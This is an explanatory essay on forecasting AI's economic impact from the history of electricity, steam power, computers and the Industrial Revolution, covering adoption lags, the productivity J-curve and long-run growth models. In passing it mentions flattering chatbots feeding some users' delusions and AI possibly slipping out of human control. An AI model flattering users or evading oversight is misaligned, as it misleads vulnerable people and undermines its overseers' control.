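# Technological history as a guide to thinking about the future of artificial intelligence

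## What it means to reason about AI from the history of technology

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on the history of earlier technologies. Writers compare AI with the steam engine, electricity, the computer, the printing press, money or the atomic bomb to draw conclusions about how fast it will spread, how it will affect work and wages, and how governments should handle it. They rely on these comparisons because a new technology has no long record of its own, and the AI systems that people most want to know about, those much more capable than today's, have no record at all.

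The choice of historical comparison matters a great deal. RAND, in a study of four historical cases of technology governance, observes that people already use comparisons between AI and other things to justify proposals for governing it. Ding and Dafoe note in *Engines of power* that theories of military innovation mostly concern fairly narrow inventions, such as nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers, although the deepest military changes arguably came from steam, electricity and the computer. A defence ministry that takes electricity as its model for AI will plan for a long change in its whole industrial base, rather than for the single decisive weapon that a comparison with the nuclear bomb would suggest.

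### Three ways of borrowing

Reasoning by historical analogy means finding features that one earlier case shares with AI and concluding that what happened then will probably happen again. Reasoning from a reference class means collecting several past cases that seem similar to the present one and measuring how often an outcome occurred or how long it took. Reasoning from a mechanism means working out the chain of causes that produced a past outcome and checking whether those causes are present now.

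People mix the three methods freely. For example, Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, proposes viewing AI as a general-purpose technology (one that most of the economy uses), an information technology and an "intelligence technology", and says that each view supplies both underlying causes and its own reference class. The differences between the methods are clearest when all three are applied to the same question, such as when AI will raise productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour.

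One could reason about AI by analogy with electricity. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but American factories made large gains only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around electric motors. If AI follows the same course, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the gains will arrive in the early 2060s. But the starting date is debatable. Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, treats AI as a development within the information and communications revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s, in which case a forty-year wait ended more than a decade ago. The analogy is debatable too. Jovanovic and Rousseau found the eras of electricity and information technology similar and predicted faster growth in the first half of this century than in the 1950s and 1960s. The economist Robert Gordon thought information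 technology was less important than electricity and did not expect such growth. The weak productivity growth of the 2010s supports Gordon's view so far.

A reference class makes the answer less dependent on one case. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and information technology all had big effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was long for steam and electricity. Steam was the slowest. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that it added little to British growth before 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. The economist Robin Hanson applies the pattern to AI in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology. He recalls that enthusiasts in the late 1990s said the internet had overturned the old economic rules, and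 that economists who pointed to the decades steam, electricity and personal computers had needed turned out to be "basically right".

Three cases are not many, though, and they support two different forecasts. Averaging the lags gives a wait of several decades. Extending the trend gives a shorter wait, because the last lag was shorter than the first two. Dafoe expects AI to bring political and economic change sooner than most earlier general-purpose technologies did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, also think this is plausible, because AI connects to information technologies already in place.

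Reasoning from a mechanism requires an account of why the lag occurred. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* says the usual account centres on the costs of "co-invention". A firm that buys a new machine must also invent new ways of working with it, which costs some firms far more than others. The paper adds that each technology brings a distinct benefit (steam supplied power, the internet eased communication), so what firms gain from adopting one is a poor guide to what they gain from the next. The resulting forecast is that productivity will rise once enough firms have reorganised, rather than by a particular date. The lag could be far shorter than it was for electricity if AI systems can do much of the reorganising themselves, by writing the new software and redesigning office procedures. More capable AI will shorten it much less if the obstacles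 are law, habit and trust.

Current statistics do not yet show whether AI is raising productivity. Output per hour in American business rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts growth at 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. AI cannot account for all of that improvement, because ChatGPT did not exist for the first three years of the later period.

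Spending on AI is also easy to mistake for gains from using it. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the same quarter, with investment in computers and related equipment up 37.4 percent. Building a data centre, like building a railway in an earlier era, adds to output in the year of construction, whether or not the computers inside it ever make an accountant or a nurse more productive.

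### General-purpose technology and transformative AI

Two terms recur throughout these arguments. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the first its standard meaning in 1995. In the summary by Jovanovic and Rousseau, a general-purpose technology has three traits:

- It is pervasive: it spreads to most sectors of the economy.
- It keeps improving, and so keeps lowering costs for its users.
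- It spawns innovation: it makes other new products and processes easier to invent.

Electricity has all three traits. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare and diplomacy, but they lack the first trait, and few writers count them as this kind of technology. None of the traits concerns speed. The belief that such technologies take effect slowly comes from historical cases, and a technology could in principle meet the definition and spread in five years.

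The second term, transformative AI, comes from the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition is based on the AI's effects, whether or not the system resembles a human mind. Because applying it requires much judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. Or it could be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons,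 that is itself the main driver of a transition on that scale.

This definition already contains a historical comparison. Every test except the one about jobs and wages refers to the two revolutions, so applying those tests requires first deciding how large the revolutions were and what drove them. Karnofsky also argues that because two such events have occurred in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, it would be a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented. A reference class of two is enough to show that such transitions can happen, but far too small to estimate how often they do.

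The size of the change is easy to underrate. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that readers confuse the term with the "fourth industrial revolution" of business literature, which usually means something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the Industrial Revolution far exceeded those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The comparison omits the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before anyone kept records.

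Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found the existing definitions too vague and proposed three levels. All of them involve what they call practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo. The levels differ in how broad the change is and how extreme:

- Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain for good, as nuclear weapons changed war.
- Transformative AI, in their usage, changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
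- Radically transformative AI shifts the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

What Karnofsky calls "transformative" is therefore what they call "radically transformative", so two people can agree that AI will be transformative while one is thinking of electricity and the other of the invention of farming. Karnofsky's sense is more common in writing on AI risk.

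### The transitions that supply the comparisons

Most of the arguments draw on a short list of episodes. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) dates writing to about 3200 BCE, printing to the 1450s and nuclear weapons to 1945. For the industrial period, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date each technology to the years when it transformed production, well after its invention.

| Transition | Rough date | What it made possible |
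|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | From about 3.3 million years ago | Cutting and pounding beyond the power of hands and teeth |
| Farming | From about 10,000 years ago | Settled life, stored food, much denser populations |
| Writing and money | Writing about 3200 BCE; coins about 600 BCE | Records, contracts, trade between strangers |
| Printing | 1450s | Cheap copies of texts |
| Steam power | Watt's patent 1769; textiles and railways 1825–1850 | Mechanical power from coal |
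| Electricity | 1860–1900 | Electric light, motors, the telephone |
| Computers | First machines 1940s; merger with telecommunications from about 1980 | Automatic calculation, storage and exchange of information |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Destruction of a city with one bomb |

Makrehchi finds such a list reassuring because every disruption on it eventually came under new norms and institutions, and none broke completely with what came before. The observation is fair, but a list of transitions that societies absorbed is a partial sample, since it excludes any that they failed to absorb. The nuclear entry is also only eight decades old.

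### Garfinkel's two levels

In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Garfinkel (2023) sorts historical precedents into two groups, depending on what AI turns out to do. In the more modest case, AI is one more general-purpose technology, like electricity or the digital computer. Such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but very gradually and in a staggered way, because many frictions delay an invention's effects. In the other case, AI ultimately replaces human labour in most domains. Garfinkel's closest parallels for this case are the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

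Garfinkel calls technologies of the second sort "revolutionary". Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* explains that these are the general-purpose technologies that support an especially deep change in how an economy produces things. Garfinkel's examples are domesticated crops and the steam engine, and the benchmark for AI is "near-complete automation".

The steam engine thus belongs to both groups. It did almost nothing for British productivity for sixty years, yet it helped to start the largest economic change on record. Crafts describes the essence of the Industrial Revolution as the invention of a new method of invention, with no rapid rise in productivity in the short run. Slow early returns from AI would therefore be poor evidence against a revolutionary outcome later. However, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that a sudden advance could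 have radical effects without any smaller ones first to serve as a warning.

The distinction also helps explain a standing disagreement between economists and AI developers. Robusto (2025), in *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect*, notes that most economists use historical patterns to project manageable changes in the labour market, while leading AI developers forecast systems that could outperform people at virtually all tasks as early as 2027. To a large extent, the two groups are forecasting different technologies. An economist who accepted the developers' premise would have only the two precedents in Garfinkel's second group to draw on.

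It is less clear how much automation would put AI in that group. Garfinkel sets the threshold at close to all human work, Karnofsky at about half, and Convergence Analysis at "a large fraction" of current tasks. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone doubt that any single invention has caused a change on this scale, because the earlier revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies and from social conditions. They add that AI may itself be such a cluster, with language, vision and robotics growing out of one underlying method.

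### AI in December 2026, and five views of where it leads

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents that take a goal, plan the steps and use software tools. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, and more than a billion people use it. Methods for monitoring these systems and making them act as their developers intend remain imperfect. AI is still far from automating nearly all work. The United States had 7.52 million job openings in September 2026, according to The Tribune, and hours worked rose slightly in the third quarter.

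Five views of what the past implies for AI shape the debate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the normal-technology view, that AI will change society over decades and under human control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they present this as a weak claim that amounts to treating AI like "other powerful general-purpose technologies". Proponents of the growth view use the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, as *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"* does, and the boldest of them expect world output to grow at least about ten times faster than it does now. Those who see AI as a social technology group it with money, writing, markets and bureaucracy, the shared systems that let large numbers of people coordinate and pass on information. Others reject all three views and argue that AI breaks the pattern, because every earlier tool needed a person to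 decide what to do with it and AI can make such decisions itself. Proponents of the nuclear view start from the danger that AI could do irreversible harm to everyone, and look to the history of the bomb for ways in which rival states might control it.

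## The view that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did

The normal-technology view takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan published in April 2025. They argue that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive, even if the models keep improving quickly. A new capability has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and companies, professions and governments have to change how they work before society feels much of the effect.

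They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor, and they expect AI to redefine work almost completely in time, as industrialisation did. They use the word to disagree with people who treat AI as something like a new species that may slip out of human control. It has still confused readers, and a review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, predicts that it will cause "constructive misinterpretation". One critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking and warns that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) could bring tremendous changes.

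A normal technology can still have unpredictable effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the examples of cars and social media, whose effects nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, because they depended on how people used it. Chatbots have already had unexpected effects, such as AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots have fed in some users. Many people had also predicted that AI would be used to manipulate elections, but the predicted manipulation had not materialised when the guide appeared in September 2025. The guide cites a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the fast-change scenario *AI 2027*. The forecast, made in 2021, was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social impact.

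The argument that AI will spread slowly is about the economy, and it is much less reassuring about misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for any organisation to reorganise. Their argument about misuse is a separate one, based mainly on how well society can defend itself and recover.

### Four stages, each with its own limit

The explanation for the delay draws on diffusion-of-innovations theory, the study of how new practices spread through a population. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages.

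| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of whether professionals work better with it | Making a capable model reliable in a real job |
| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it; safety |
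| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and social norms |

The limit on invention is the weakest of the four. Kapoor and Narayanan note that AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades because other ideas were in fashion. They also cite an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas gain attention less easily in fields that publish more papers. AI models have nevertheless improved rapidly since the essay appeared. Kapoor and Narayanan say, however, that their argument would hold even if methods could improve arbitrarily fast.

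Turning a method into a product takes longer because a test score is a poor guide to usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but answering exam questions is not a lawyer's job. Clients need a system that gets the work right nearly every time, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the difference between doing well on tests and being this dependable the "capability-reliability gap". They compare AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because engineers had to make each round of driving safe before attempting a larger one. In many companies, the knowledge a product would need exists only in employees' heads, so developers have to learn it one industry, and sometimes one firm, at a time.

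This gap has narrowed since 2025. The authors themselves wrote in May 2026 of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. That is an advance on the systems they first described, but it doesn't change the two later stages.

During early adoption, people find out what a tool is good for and where it fails. Nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can harm someone. Kapoor and Narayanan compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. In most, officials and firms still relied on decades-old techniques that are simple enough to inspect.

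The record of one newer tool suggests there is reason for such caution. Epic, a hospital software company, built a system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions in the tests relied partly on doctors having already spotted the illness.

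Adaptation is slower and less certain because it requires many people to change together. A user can change a habit alone, but replacing an air traffic control system requires pilots, airlines and airports to coordinate. According to the guide, American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. Slow adaptation also delays the earlier stages. Narayanan argues that AI developers have finished learning from the internet and that their systems must now learn by doing, which they can do only once people are using them.

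### Why better models would not remove the limits

A natural objection is that a sufficiently capable AI would overcome all these obstacles. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that most of the obstacles lie outside the AI itself. An AI might know more medicine and reason better than any medical researcher, but it would still need permission to test a drug on people, volunteers to take it, and months or years to observe the effects. The same is true of economic policy, because societies will not let anyone experiment on them at will. Kapoor and Narayanan apply this answer even to AI that improves its own design, though they concede in the guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives.

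Their second argument is that earlier technologies such as word processors, databases and the internet have already sped up the easy parts of office work, so the parts that AI now takes over are seldom the ones delaying the rest. Suppose a building project takes ten months to win approval: one for the architects to draw up the application and nine for the planning authority to consider it. An AI that could draft the application instantly would shorten the wait by only a tenth. In law and scientific research, competition may cancel even that saving. If AI helps both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many motions, for example, the case ends no sooner.

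News about AI models should therefore not change anyone's mind about the normal-technology view. The guide criticizes readers who came to favor the view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, and adds that a breakthrough should not turn them against it either. This is consistent, but it means that only evidence about use and economic effects can test the view, and such evidence arrives late.

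The two arguments are strongest where time or legal permission limits the spread of AI, and weaker where the limit is a shortage of skilled labour. For example, proponents of this view pointed out in 2025 that social media recommendation systems need up to a million lines of hand-written code around the learning model. AI now writes so much code that this obstacle has shrunk. Proponents infer how long the remaining obstacles will take to overcome from history, mainly the electrification of American factories.

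### How electricity changed the factory

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) told that story to puzzled economists. He asked why a wave of inventions in electronics had brought such disappointing gains in productivity, and looked for an answer in the history of the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long iron shaft, usually hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion from the shaft down to each machine and up to shafts on other floors. As a result, according to History News Network, factories were stacked on many floors around a central engine, with all the drive belts running at the same speed. Managers had to place machines where the shafts could reach them, even when a different layout would have better suited the order of the work. The shafts also kept turning,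 and wasting power through friction, when only a few machines were in use.

Electricity replaced this arrangement between about 1880 and 1930, in the three steps that *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* sets out:

1. Owners removed the steam engine and put one large electric motor in its place. The shafts and belts stayed, and so did the layout of the building and the routine of the work, so the gain was small.
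2. They divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a motor of its own. They could now stop one group without stopping the others, but many plants kept their old steam equipment running alongside and so paid for two systems at once.
3. They gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts altogether.

The third step made the large gains possible. Without overhead shafts, a factory did not need several reinforced floors packed closely around a source of power. Firms could put up cheaper, light single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order in which materials passed through them. Managers also had to learn how to run these factories. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that workers gained more autonomy, that firms had to hire and train them differently, and that industries found out what worked only by experiment.

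The horsepower figures that Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, compiled make it possible to follow the change decade by decade.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Share of motor power running on purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% |

Electric motors supplied about a twentieth of factory power in 1900 and somewhat more than half in 1920, nearly forty years after Edison opened his New York station. Devine (1983) gives similar figures, with steam engines providing around 80 percent of capacity at the turn of the century and electric motors about 78 percent in 1929. The right-hand column helps explain the timing. Early on, most factories that wanted electricity had to generate it themselves, and they began buying most of it from power companies only during the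 1910s.

David gave another reason for the delay. The savings from electricity did not cover the cost of scrapping a steam-driven mill's building and engine while they still worked. New plants in growing industries therefore electrified first, and the rest followed as their old equipment wore out.

When the gains came, they were large and widespread. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe a marked acceleration in manufacturing productivity after the First World War, as the new factories saved on buildings and equipment and raised output per worker. Productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the decade before in 13 of 14 major industry groups. A technology useful in only a few trades could hardly have produced that pattern. Electricity was only one cause, and David roughly estimated that the growth of electric motors accounted for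 about half of the acceleration. The assembly line was spreading in the same years, and a sharp fall in immigration gave employers another reason to economise on labour.

Evidence from individual plants complicates the idea that electricity did little good until factories had new buildings. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron assembled records of North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926 and found that those who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not. Some adopters may therefore have gained well before national statistics showed any improvement, and part of the national delay reflected how few factories had electrified. AI could likewise bring clear gains to some firms many years before national figures rise.

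### Steam, computers and the Solow paradox

Steam took even longer to raise productivity. Nicholas Crafts estimated that it added about 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and about 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution did not peak, at roughly 0.4 points a year, until the 1850s and 1860s, close to a century after Watt's patent. The early engines burned a lot of coal, and a water wheel remained cheaper for many mill owners. Steam contributed much more after engineers had developed efficient high-pressure engines and used them in railways and steamships.

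Computers seemed to follow the same pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American companies had been buying computers for two decades, yet since the early 1970s output per hour had grown only about half as fast as in the years after the Second World War. Economists called this the Solow paradox, and David's paper was an answer to it. David wrote that an observer in 1900 could have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

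Sceptics objected that computers and electric motors had little in common. David defended the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*. Economists had treated three explanations of the paradox as rivals: statisticians were failing to measure the benefits of computers, enthusiasts had expected too much of them, and firms needed time to learn how to use them. David also argued that the shift to a new general-purpose technology is likely to produce all three effects at once.

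American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, but only for about a decade. The longer record of computing suggests that a major technology may never produce a lasting rise in growth, even after a delay. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy has kept growing at roughly 2 percent a year. Half a century is long enough for firms to reorganise. Computers may have kept growth from slowing as older technologies ran out of improvements, so they could have been important without producing a boom. If AI follows that precedent, growth will not speed up even after firms have had time to adapt.

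### The productivity J-curve

Delay alone would leave productivity flat at first, but *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why measured productivity may even fall before it rises. When a company buys a machine, statisticians record an investment. When its staff spend months redesigning procedures and retraining one another, the company is investing too, but statisticians mostly record the wages and the lower output. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published by Faster, Please!, makes the same point about learning in general. Learning takes time and money but adds nothing to current output, so an innovation can seem to hurt productivity growth at first.

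Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units of goods a year. For two years, the firm assigns ten of them to reorganising the work around a new technology. The new methods then make everyone 15 percent more productive.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Recorded output | Recorded output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
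| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 3 onwards | 100 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 |

In the first two years the firm is as efficient as before, because each year it makes 90 units of goods and about 10 units' worth of better organisation. Statisticians count only the goods, so they record a 10 percent fall in efficiency. From the third year they overstate the gain. The firm has invested 20 units' worth of labour in the new methods. If it takes 5 units a year to provide a return on that investment and keep the methods up to date, the true gain in efficiency is 10 units. Statisticians credit the firm with all 15 extra units because they never recorded the investment. On a graph, recorded efficiency dips and then climbs above its true level, roughly in the shape of a J.

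Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that counting the hidden investment associated with computers and software would put American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16 percent above the official measure.

The J-curve makes it easier to hold the normal-technology view when productivity data are weak, but it is a risky argument because a firm that wastes a tenth of its labour on a useless technology will show the same dip. The productivity figures don't distinguish the two cases until the third year, so anyone who cites the curve before then needs separate evidence that firms are really reorganising and that the new methods work where firms have tried them.

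### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

How long the gains last depends on what kind of invention AI is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI, which produces text, images, code and the like, with three older inventions.

The light bulb let people see better at work and have fewer accidents. Productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing bulbs, and the extra growth ended when they all had them. If such an invention raises output per hour by 5 percent over ten years, it adds about half a percentage point of growth in each of those years and nothing afterwards, though output per hour stays 5 percent higher. The dynamo was a general-purpose technology that prompted further inventions, such as the redesigned factory. Each brought its own temporary rise in growth, and these overlapped, so growth stayed higher for longer. The microscope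 made research more efficient. An invention of this kind can raise growth for as long as researchers use it, because it makes every later discovery easier.

Many of the best-known results about generative AI do not show which of the three it resembles. Baily and colleagues list experiments in which it made call-centre staff 14 percent more productive and helped programmers finish a task 56 percent faster, but a light bulb saves time on particular tasks too. They also report a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 80 percent of the firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall earnings, and they allow that the technology may prove no more important than earlier advances in information technology.

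Those who compare AI to the dynamo look for signs of the three traits that define a general-purpose technology, which are wide use, further invention and continued improvement. Survey estimates of the share of firms using AI ranged from 9 to 72 percent, depending on the firms covered and the wording of the question. The evidence of further invention is more informative. Companies have built new products around the models, such as programming assistants and agents, and have changed some of their own processes. For instance, designers who once drew one object at a time may now set up a system that generates many valid designs. The models also kept doing more for the same money, which is the kind of improvement that matters economically. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024.

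The case for comparing AI to the microscope rests on signs that generative AI makes observation, analysis, communication and organisation more efficient in research, and on indicators from patents, companies' earnings calls and the topics of users' queries. These indicators are more direct evidence of where people apply AI than of how many extra discoveries result. The growing use of AI in AI research since then strengthens this part of the case.

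Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope. They still side with the normal-technology view on timing, because economies have taken a long time to integrate revolutionary technologies in the past. However, while factories have to change before they can benefit from a better dynamo, a better microscope could speed up the inventions that those changes depend on.

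### Whether software needs a rebuilt factory

Critics of the comparison with electricity point out that people can use a chatbot without rebuilding their workplaces, and that a new model reaches every subscriber on the day of its release. The guide accepts that this is a change. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper and connections faster, whereas people now have to decide at once whether to use AI. But the guide argues that instant access has probably sped up diffusion only slightly, because access was just one of many steps.

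An insurance company might give its staff an AI system that can assess a claim in a minute. If each claim must still pass through the same three departments, customers will notice little difference. This is like attaching an electric motor to the old shaft. To gain more, the company has to decide which claims the system may settle alone, who will check its decisions and who pays when it is wrong. It may then need to convince a regulator that the new procedure treats customers fairly.

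Such rules are tightest where mistakes have serious consequences. Doctors who rely on AI can still be sued for malpractice and are still bound by professional codes and medical device regulations, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Governments can also add limits after something goes wrong. After automated trading appeared to contribute to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, American authorities introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading.

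This reply shows that there will be some delay, but not that it will last forty years. Electricity spread slowly partly because owners were unwilling to scrap sturdy old buildings, but most office procedures have no resale value to protect. Machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, is a more recent example. According to Baily and colleagues, it began to gain traction outside the internet giants around 2018, nearly ten years after those companies started using it at scale. Early adopters were often firms that had been digital from their founding and had little to reorganise, much as new plants were the first to electrify. New companies built around AI could shorten the delay again by taking customers from those that fail to adapt. This will be easier in software or marketing than in medicine or law, where newcomers need the same licences and face the same risk of lawsuits as existing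 firms.

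## The view that AI could raise growth as the Industrial Revolution did

Proponents of the growth view take the Industrial Revolution as their model for AI because it increased the rate of economic growth. They argue that if AI removed the shortage of human labour that now limits production, world output, the value of everything people produce in a year, could grow many times faster than its present rate of about 3 percent. People who take electricity as the model expect AI to raise productivity while the economy keeps growing at roughly its usual pace.

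Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) contrasts two of them. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the next few years, while the research group Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20 percent a year under certain conditions. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth, and in less than three years at 30 percent, the usual threshold for explosive growth.

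### The long record of world output

The case for taking the higher figures seriously begins with estimates of prehistoric output. Nobody measured output for most of the past, so economic historians multiply the estimated population by what a person needed to survive. This works tolerably well because most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman's 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, starts with 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, each living on $400 a year in 1990 prices, for a total of $1.6 billion.

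Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, used a similar series in *Hyperbolic growth* to list how long each doubling of world output took, starting from the year 0.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

Doubling times became much shorter until about 1975 and have lengthened slightly since. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) describes the same pattern in growth rates. World output first grew faster than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3 percent around 1400, and faster than 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took more than six thousand years and the next took five hundred. Another would bring growth to 30 percent a year, and simply extending the trend would put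 it within decades.

Whether the trend is meaningful depends on what caused it, and there are two main interpretations. One is that history consists of a few eras of steady growth, with a jump in the growth rate from each era to the next. The other is that growth has sped up continuously because a larger economy grows faster.

### Separate growth eras

Hanson (1998) put this view in mathematical form in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He modeled world output over two million years as three eras, each with its own fixed doubling time.

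| Era | Time for output to double | When it became the larger part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million years ago |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last row looks odd because output was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. Hanson's explanation is that the world was still in the middle of a slow change from farming to industry. Farming replaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factory techniques improved farms, so the old economy lingered. On this account, growth should have kept rising towards 11 or 12 percent a year, but it did not. By Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

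A simpler version, in which the eras do not affect one another, gives the industrial era a more realistic doubling time of 15 years. But it requires an extra era, beginning around 1730 with a doubling time of 58 years, that is hard to match with anything in recorded history.

In each of Hanson's three eras, growth was more than a hundred times faster than in the previous one (for hunting, the comparison is with the growth of animal brains). If the next jump were of similar size, output would double about every two weeks. The simpler version gives a doubling time of anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years. There have been too few transitions to place much confidence in either result or in the estimated dates. When Hanson assumed that industry would last for as many doublings as hunting or farming had, the preferred version put the next transition in 1976 or 1996.

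Hanson's account suggests looking for early signs of a new era in small, fast-growing parts of the economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling only about once a century, so a small part of the economy may have been growing at the industrial rate long before the whole did. The AI industry's fast growth could be a similar sign. But Hanson also notes that activities growing much faster than the economy nearly always slow down as they approach the limits set by its size.

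### One continuous acceleration

The economist Michael Kremer proposed the second reading in 1993, using estimates of population that went back a million years. Roodman applied it to output. In its simplest form, the equation is

dY/dt = aY²

where Y is output, t is time and a is a constant. Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is aY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. This differs from ordinary exponential growth, where the rate stays the same however large the economy becomes.

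Under this equation, output takes 1/(2aY) years to double from any starting level Y. If the first doubling takes 100 years, growth must begin at 0.5 percent a year. The second doubling starts from twice the output, so it takes half the time.

| Doubling | Growth rate at its start | Years it takes | Years elapsed at its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5% | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 1% | 50 | 150 |
| 3rd | 2% | 25 | 175 |
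| 4th | 4% | 12.5 | 187.5 |
| 5th | 8% | 6.25 | 193.75 |
| 6th | 16% | 3.125 | 196.875 |

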